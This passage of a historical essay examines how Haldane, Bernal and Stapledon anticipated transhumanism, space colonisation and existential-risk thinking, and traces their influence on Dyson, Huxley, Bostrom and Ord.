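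Bernal also doesn't expect the danger to pass as people grow wiser. In his clearest statement about safety, he says they will know more, want more and dare more, "and in daring will risk their own destruction". He says this without regret, and calls such daring the essential quality of life.

In the last chapter, Bernal says that his scheme, or something like it, has "about an even chance of occurring". The scheme is humanity's transformation into one or more new species through life in space and mechanised bodies. He is not estimating the chance of extinction or survival. He gives no date or calculation, so readers can infer little from the figure beyond how seriously he took the scheme.

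Bernal doubts that everyone would take part. Scientists, technicians and people who think like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might transform themselves while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty. Scientific rulers would keep the masses docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". He concedes that scientists still depend on outside labour and on recruits from every class, and that they feel loyal to the rest of humanity. He expects these ties to weaken, especially in a future Soviet state where scientific institutions gradually became the government.

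Bernal thought altered and unaltered humans might be unable to share a planet, in which case the altered beings would reduce the numbers of the unaltered "in self-defense". He calls space a very convenient solution, since the altered beings could live there and leave the Earth to the old humanity. The Earth would become a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would never realise they were being observed. Bernal says this arrangement should please both sides, but admits that it somehow doesn't.

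Bernal treats space as a refuge in one passage. If hostility to science swept the Earth, he writes, science would already be on its way to the stars. He cares most that inquiry survives, even if the inquirers are not human in any ordinary sense.

### Eighteen human species

Stapledon (1930), in *Last and First Men*, also imagines humanity's descendants replacing it, but he says in the preface that the book is an essay in myth, not a prophecy. He imagined "for aesthetic purposes that our race will destroy itself", and he hopes the League of Nations will prevent this. The narrator, a member of the eighteenth and last human species, lives on Neptune two billion years from now and tells the story by influencing the mind of a writer in Einstein's time. According to Matthew De Abaitua, in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, the idea came to Stapledon on the coast of Anglesey,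 when he saw a colony of seals among the waves and suddenly imagined humanity's whole future.

In Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, the First Men, who are the present species, fall twice. Their World State uses most of its power on religious flying displays and collapses when the coal runs out, less than five thousand years after Newton. The narrator remarks that one might have expected civilisation to recover within a few generations, but it takes 100,000 years. Germ warfare has damaged people's minds, and the survivors live on "a used planet", with no coal or oil and the remaining metals too deep for hand tools. Stapledon gives detailed reasons for the fear of permanent collapse that Moynihan attributes to Haldane, although civilisation returns in Stapledon's story.

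It returns in Patagonia, where scientists learn to release energy by annihilating the atoms of a certain element. The rulers feed their workers well but treat them as children. During a dispute over whether miners may teach the trade to their sons, rioters seize a power unit and tamper with it until it explodes. The explosion sets off deposits of the element all over the world. Only 35 of the 200 million people survive, the crew of a ship in the Arctic ice. Some of them settle in Siberia and engrave their knowledge on stone tablets, which their descendants eventually cannot read. Nearly ten million years pass before those descendants spread into Asia again, and a second human species follows.

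The next failure comes from remaking the body. The Third Men treat the breeding of animals as an art, and then apply it to themselves. One party argues that the brain is the distinctively human organ and that machines should do everything else. Bernal had argued much the same, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Stapledon had read him. The party uses breeding and changes to germ cells and embryos to produce a brain that fills a concrete turret forty feet wide. The brain enjoys discovering and making things, and has almost no other feelings. It comes to rule its makers, and after 3,000 years it creates some 10,000 more of its kind.

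When the Great Brains' research stalls, they demand more work from the Third Men and order them to slaughter all useless animals. The Third Men rebel, expecting to win by cutting off the Brains' electricity and food. But the Brains have secretly bred an army that they control by telepathy, and they exterminate everyone else except some captives kept for experiments. Over thousands of years, they learn from these captives that people value love and art as seriously as the Brains value knowledge. They conclude that they were blind to this because they have too little body, which they can't correct, so they design a better-balanced species, the Fifth Men, who eventually destroy them. The Third Men failed as makers because they enlarged one human faculty and left out the rest, whereas Bernal's brains would at least have had a lifetime in a body first.

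The Fifth Men build a splendid civilisation of ten billion people and then discover that the Moon is approaching. Haldane's humans had caused this themselves with their tide engines, but the Fifth Men never find the cause. A later species traces it to a connection between a planet's gravitation and its culture. The Fifth Men fear that redesigning themselves for another planet would spoil their nature, so they set out to change Venus instead. Their machines split its ocean into hydrogen and oxygen. The oxygen poisons the planet's intelligent, swordfish-shaped inhabitants, who respond with explosives.

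After every attempt to negotiate fails, the Fifth Men consider whether they have any right to go on. They reason that humanity will otherwise die, that the natives of Venus appear to be the lower species, and that the natives are doomed anyway because the radioactive atoms that sustain them are running out. Then they send submarines to kill all the natives. They come to think it "terrible, but right" and, unlike Haldane's narrator, can't shake off the guilt. Venus can support only a hundredth of their population, and disease and heat soon reduce the survivors to a few island tribes, which continue the human line without its civilisation.

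A second forced migration goes worse. When a cloud of gas is about to strike the Sun, the Eighth Men hastily design a dwarf species for Neptune. Its civilisation crumbles and its descendants become grazing animals, predators and seals. About 300 million years after the collision, a hunted, rabbit-like creature moves into the scrub, slowly develops hands and a larger brain, and becomes the Tenth Men. Much later the Eighteenth Men, who can join their minds across the whole species, are hoping to settle the galaxy when radiation from a diseased star begins to affect the Sun. The cause may be natural or the "unwise tamperings" of intelligent beings near that star.

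The Last Men have perhaps 30,000 years, and cannot move Neptune away fast enough to escape. They try to scatter artificial spores among the stars, hoping that some will evolve towards intelligence, though not into human beings. Twenty thousand years later, fewer than twenty of several hundred launching stations have been able to operate, and the radiation has destroyed the Last Men's finest mental powers. Only the spores might survive, and nobody on Neptune will live to learn whether any of them grow.

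### Extinction or apocalypse?

According to Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, belief in plenitude and in a moral cosmos once made extinction unthinkable. The novel keeps traces of both beliefs.

In *Last and First Men*, intelligence returns after every collapse except the last, even when humanity's descendants have become rabbit-like animals. On Venus, the same kinds of empire, religion and class conflict recur for 200 million years. This resembles the older belief in recurrence, except that nothing guarantees the return. It depends on descendants staying alive, often by luck, and at one point the Siberian settlement is down to two men and one woman. The narrator says that a microbe or a change of climate could easily have ended humanity at any stage. The Tenth Men's hands and brains are also partly new organs, so evolution has produced something different rather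 than restoring what was lost.

Humanity lasts so long in Stapledon's story partly because he calls every intelligent descendant "man". Our own species is gone within about ten million years, which is half of one per cent of the story's span.

By Moynihan's definition, the end on Neptune is extinction, because an accident kills good and bad alike and nobody judges them. The Last Men's attitude is closer to apocalypse. They see human history as a finished work of tragic art, and they believe that past events have "eternal being", so what was good is never wholly lost. They also hope that a cosmic mind will one day awaken and embrace every spirit that ever lived, which would be something like a resurrection. But they don't know that it will, and they accept that if it doesn't, the victims of history remain only victims.

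Stapledon then takes away much of this comfort. In the epilogue the damaged Last Men can hardly remember their vision and find their end "merely hideous". The youngest of them restores their courage with a speech about the beauty of the whole, though he too asks whether the whole is really beautiful. He is certain only that humanity has been a kind of music and that "it is very good to have been man", which a person could believe without believing in any cosmic plan.

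Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that extinction ends all ability to look back. Stapledon gets round this by having his narrator speak shortly before the end and send the account into the past. This gives a real extinction some of the comfort of an apocalypse, because somebody can still find a meaning in the complete story. De Abaitua quotes a 1937 letter in which Stapledon told H.G. Wells that thinking about the universe as a whole was philosophically futile, but that he let it come out as myth because this gave him "a sort of emotional stability". He seems to have needed the consolation more than he believed in it.

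### *Star Maker*

In *Last and First Men* Stapledon follows a single lineage, so each disaster could be bad luck. In *Star Maker* (1937) he sends the disembodied mind of an English narrator to many inhabited planets. Some of their peoples survive crises like Europe's in the 1930s, and others destroy themselves. The comparison makes self-destruction look like a general danger for intelligent life, which is presumably why Moynihan calls the novel a comparative study of omnicide. Stapledon also shows what the survivors can achieve, including, as De Abaitua points out, the structure around a star that the physicist Freeman Dyson later made famous. Bernal had likewise wanted people to use the stars' energy.

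But the many worlds also soften the loss of any one, because minds elsewhere can carry on, as the early Copernican astronomers supposed. The Last Men on Neptune have less of that consolation, because as far as they can tell, no other mind in the galaxy has advanced further than theirs.

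## How far do these books anticipate transhumanism and the study of existential risk?

In his timeline, Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with combining seven ideas around 1930 and says Stapledon took the combination further in 1937. The table shows whether each idea appears in Haldane's *Daedalus* and "The Last Judgment", Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, and Stapledon's two novels. "Partly" means the writer mentions the idea only in passing or presents a weak version of it.

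| Idea | Haldane | Bernal | Stapledon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term potential | Yes: a civilisation that could last as long as the galaxy | Yes: people prolong the life of the universe | Yes: two billion years of human species |
| Existential risk | Yes: tidal power brings down the Moon | Partly: people might settle for comfort permanently | Yes: the Patagonian explosion and the end on Neptune |
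| Space colonisation | Yes: Venus, then Jupiter and the stars | Yes: hollow globes, then other stars | Yes: Venus and Neptune |
| Astroengineering | Partly: people slow the Earth's rotation by accident | Yes: stars become heat engines | Yes: a new atmosphere for Venus, structures around stars |
| Transhumanism | Yes, with misgivings | Yes: brains in cylinders, then linked minds | Yes, though some attempts go badly wrong |
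| Bioenhancement | Yes: mainly selective breeding | Partly: a first step towards mechanical bodies | Yes: breeding and changes to embryos |
| Civilisational pitfalls | Yes: exhausted fuel and complacency | Yes: hostility to science and a divided species | Yes: a dark age of 100,000 years |

Between them, Haldane and Bernal cover all seven ideas, but neither has a full version of every one. Bernal is weakest on existential risk. He comes closest when he worries that contented people might give up on progress permanently. That would now be classed as an existential risk, but Bernal thought continued progress more likely.

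Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) contains all seven ideas, but Moynihan's timeline leaves it out. If a single writer has to hold all the ideas, Stapledon was the first of the three to do so, and the timeline would then have the right date but the wrong names. Moynihan could reply that Stapledon was writing a myth, and that a novelist who depicts an idea isn't necessarily arguing for it.

Haldane's migrants go into space to escape danger, while Bernal's colonists go mainly for energy and room. The argument that people must settle space to survive is therefore more Haldane's than Bernal's, though it predates both writers.

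### Earlier claimants

Moynihan's own timeline lists earlier versions of most of the seven ideas. He dates the first notions of long-term human potential to the 1790s, when they came together in the work of Condorcet and others. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, reacting to Malthus's theory of overpopulation, imagined that people would exhaust their resources, civilisation would collapse, and the species would then blow itself up. He also imagined moving part of the economy off the Earth to prevent this. Odoevsky had versions of omnicide, civilisational pitfalls and expansion into space more than eighty years before Haldane and Bernal.

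In the 1890s two other Russians, Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, went further and concluded that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving Earth. In 1895 Tsiolkovsky imagined a sphere around the Sun that would capture all its light, and suggested rebuilding the Solar System to make civilisation more secure. In 1911, according to Moynihan's BBC essay, he calculated that a rocket using the energy in radium could reach the nearest star in 10 to 40 years. That would require an average speed of roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the speed of light. Humanity could then move from star to star and outlive the Sun.

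By 1911, Tsiolkovsky had at least four of the seven ideas, and he had connected them by arguing that people have a long future, that they could lose it, and that they can protect it by settling and rebuilding space. Moynihan's claim for Haldane and Bernal depends on what they added, the remaking of the human body. That idea also had a loose Russian precedent, since Fedorov wanted people to abolish death and use science to bring back the dead.

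The political theorists Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, give Moynihan some independent support. They note that Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin had already hoped to improve human beings. After Darwin, and especially after biologists combined natural selection with Mendel's genetics, people could argue that humanity might take control of its own evolution. Eugenicists also wanted longer lives and greater abilities. On this account, the interwar transhumanists stood out because they tied those aims to a human destiny in space. Like Moynihan, Bell and Taillandier begin with Haldane and Bernal. But they cover Britain and the United States, and they acknowledge that Russia had its own tradition, so it is safer to call Haldane and Bernal the first in English than the first anywhere.

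The American geologist Chamberlin had a theory of duty, which the three British writers mostly lacked. He proposed in 1899 that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and suggested that human activity was already altering the future climate. He wanted people to regulate their actions for the sake of "generations that may live tens of thousands of years hence". He also warned that a long habitable future is only an opportunity, which people might fail to take. In Moynihan's account, he says nothing about giving humans new bodies.

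Moynihan's timeline doesn't mention Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman who was permanently injured in the First World War. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), Korzybski argued that science advances geometrically while law and other institutions advance only arithmetically. If both start at 1, and science doubles each generation while law gains 1, then after ten generations science stands at 1,024 and law at 11. Korzybski thought the strain would build up until war or revolution forced institutions to catch up, and he hoped that mathematics and engineering methods could speed up social progress instead. Haldane made much the same point two years later in *Daedalus*, when he remarked that mankind must adjust its morality to its powers. But Korzybski was mainly explaining wars, and his argument doesn't require space travel or a new kind of human being.

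These examples narrow Moynihan's claim about the combination but don't refute it. Tsiolkovsky had already developed the cosmic half, eugenicists were promoting the biological half, and the British writers put the two together.

### Who read them?

Some later writers resemble Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon because they had read them, and others may have reached similar ideas independently. Among the three, Bernal plainly borrowed ectogenesis from Haldane. Bell and Taillandier say in a note that Stapledon "drew heavily" on both men, but cite only Stapledon's own books. Stapledon very likely did draw on Haldane, since he too has humans flee a falling Moon for Venus. His use of Bernal is less certain, because Bernal's book came out only a year before *Last and First Men*.

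Freeman Dyson acknowledged the influence of these writers most clearly. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he said he took the idea of an artificial biosphere around a star from Stapledon. When Birkbeck College in London invited him to give its annual Bernal Lecture in 1972, he chose Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* as his subject. According to *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, he concluded that Bernal had been largely right, because people had gone into space, surgeons were replacing organs, and opponents of technology had organised themselves much as Bernal had feared.

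Dyson then departed from Bernal, who had expected machinery to replace much of the living body. Dyson wanted to fill space with more life, and he proposed engineering new organisms, including trees that could grow on comets, where water and nitrogen are plentiful. He gave the lecture years after helping to design Orion, a spaceship that nuclear explosions would have propelled, so the lecture doesn't show that Bernal first interested him in space.

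Bernal's influence on later space colonies is harder to establish. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, Dyson's neighbour in Princeton, popularised plans for large settlements in orbit. Dyson liked the aim but told O'Neill that he found the "standardized prefab communities" repellently bureaucratic. Designers in the 1970s called one of O'Neill's colonies a Bernal sphere because of the likeness, but the name doesn't show that O'Neill got the design from Bernal. One important difference is that O'Neill's sphere would rotate to give its residents weight, while Bernal's residents would float.

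The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called Bernal's book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made", as Bell and Taillandier record. He also named Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which he had found in a public library as a boy, as one of the great influences on his life.

The word "transhumanism" has a separate origin. Julian Huxley, a biologist who helped build the modern theory of evolution along with Haldane, is usually credited with coining it, often in 1927. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, uses Huxley's private papers to correct the date. In a note of 11 February 1951, Huxley wrote that a character in T.S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* used the word "transhuman", and asked himself why the religion of the future should not be called transhumanism. He used the term publicly that April, in two lectures in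 Washington, and brought it to a wider audience in a 1957 book of essays. The mistaken date probably arose because he also reissued a 1927 book in 1957. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, though without the evolutionary meaning.

Huxley held transhumanist ideas long before he used the word "transhumanism" for them. In a collection of essays from 1923, the year of *Daedalus*, he suggested that evolution could become conscious through the human mind. In 1939, he and Haldane joined other biologists in a statement in *Nature* about improving the population's heredity, which gave priority to health, intelligence and sympathy for others. Huxley looks more like Haldane's colleague than his follower. He had little interest in space, and Bell and Taillandier quote his view that journeys to other planets were "possibilities for the remote future only".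 The man who gave transhumanism its English name therefore left out space travel, which is half of the combination that Moynihan credits to Haldane and Bernal.

Historians disagree about whether Huxley influenced the transhumanist movement that grew up from the 1970s onwards. Natasha Vita-More, one of its pioneers, thinks his transhumanism has little or nothing to do with the movement, and the historian Elise Bohan calls the link an error. The historian Alison Bashford sees a clear connection through eugenics. Dunér argues that Huxley helped to create a shared picture of a desirable future that later transhumanists adapted. Dunér also cites research showing that transhumanists have chosen their intellectual ancestors strategically, some going back as far as Gilgamesh.

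That habit makes claims of descent hard to judge. Bell and Taillandier write that Haldane and Bernal had a huge influence on later futurists, citing the sociologist James Hughes, who in 2004 called transhumanists "descendants of Haldane". Hughes's phrase is good evidence that he admired Haldane, but much weaker evidence that the movement's founders got their ideas from him.

### Bostrom and Ord

The link to the study of existential risk is weaker still. Bostrom discussed Haldane and Bernal in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), but he had introduced the concept of existential risk three years earlier. Bell and Taillandier name a different antecedent that he acknowledged, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler had worked on space colonies with O'Neill, so Bernal could have influenced Bostrom indirectly through O'Neill and Drexler, but nobody has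 documented a link between Bernal and O'Neill.

The case for a link between these books and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also rests on resemblance. Urbanomic, the publisher of *X-Risk*, says in its description of the book that today's discussions "emerged from and grew out of the broader sweep of human history", which is too general to settle the matter. Moynihan's timeline includes several sources closer in time to Ord, among them Jonathan Schell on nuclear war in 1982, Derek Parfit on the special badness of extinction in 1984, and John Leslie's book on the end of the world in 1996. In the BBC essay, Moynihan calls his story of radium and long-term thinking "near-forgotten". If so, later writers probably had to work out much of it again.

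Still, the books do resemble later work on existential risk. Bostrom's definition of the term, which Hear This Idea quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens* in particular. Like Stapledon and Bernal, he thinks the disappearance of our species need not be a catastrophe if worthy successors replace it.

But Bostrom argues that people can't learn to handle existential risks by trial and error, because humanity may not recover from the first error. In *Daedalus*, Haldane was more confident that humanity would get a second chance, but his view was closer to Bostrom's by "The Last Judgment", in which the people who stay on Earth don't get one.

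The interwar writers also made almost no attempt to estimate the risks. Hear This Idea reproduces Ord's estimates for the next hundred years:

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates are personal judgements, but they let him rank the dangers. By his figures, human-made risks are about 1,700 times as large as natural ones. Haldane's nearest equivalent is his thousand-to-one estimate for a passing body over a million years, which averages less than one chance in ten million per century. He gave no odds for the disaster he thought most probable, and Bernal's "even chance" referred to his scheme for transforming humanity.

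Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk covers only the coming century. If humanity faced that risk in every century, its chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. A species can't expect to last for millions of years unless it makes the risk per century extremely small. Haldane and Stapledon described futures of that length without asking how low the risk would have to be for people to reach them.

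Neither Haldane nor Stapledon developed a plan for identifying and reducing the various ways humanity might end. Haldane's migrants prepare to escape one disaster, and Stapledon's Last Men respond to a danger that has already arrived. Outside the stories, both men supported serious proposals for preventing war. Stapledon hoped the League of Nations would succeed, and Haldane wanted a world government.

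### Politics and panic

Bell and Taillandier think historians should read transhumanism as political thought. They find that most of its supporters, whether socialist or liberal, share three beliefs: that changing human nature matters more than designing better institutions, that an elite should lead, and that humanity as a whole matters more than any nation. Most supporters also want to extend human power into space, an aim Bell and Taillandier call "cosmos-politanism".

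Moynihan's seven headings omit the question of who would be in charge. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead. Haldane speculated that within a century or so biologists might be able to alter human emotions, and Bell and Taillandier connect this with his hope of overcoming nationalism. Haldane and Bernal also wanted to abolish capitalism. Bostrom keeps their reliance on experts but not their socialism. He would mostly strengthen existing states and markets with better global rules. The interwar books predict the technological aims of today's transhumanists well but their politics badly.

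Hughes's phrase about Haldane's descendants also suggests that today's quarrels over changing the human body began in the 1920s. The suggestion has some merit, because Haldane's ideas already had opponents then. The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered *Daedalus* in 1924 with a pessimistic book called *Icarus*. Moynihan doesn't endorse everyone who now wants to save humanity by settling space. Harper reports that in 2021 Moynihan mocked billionaire "space barons" for neglecting problems on Earth.

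*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) gives a less flattering history of the 1920s. It describes an "extinction panic" among elites who feared losing their privileges and believed that people were too vicious to save themselves. Harper quotes Churchill, who wrote in 1924 that mankind now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination", and cites Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out humanity. The play so alarmed a Japanese biologist in 1923 that he set out to build benevolent robots.

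Harper and Moynihan could both be right about the decade, since frightened people can still notice a real danger, and Harper accepts that some of today's fears are justified. Harper's account suits Churchill better than Haldane. He quotes Haldane's remark of 1925 that if people could use the energy inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them from annihilation. Moynihan could add this clear statement of omnicide to his case. But the remark comes from *Callinicus*, in which Haldane defended chemical weapons as more humane than high explosives, so he can't have been panicking about every new weapon. Harper's best example of people acting to reduce a danger is the Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical and biological weapons that governments signed in the same year Haldane was defending gas.
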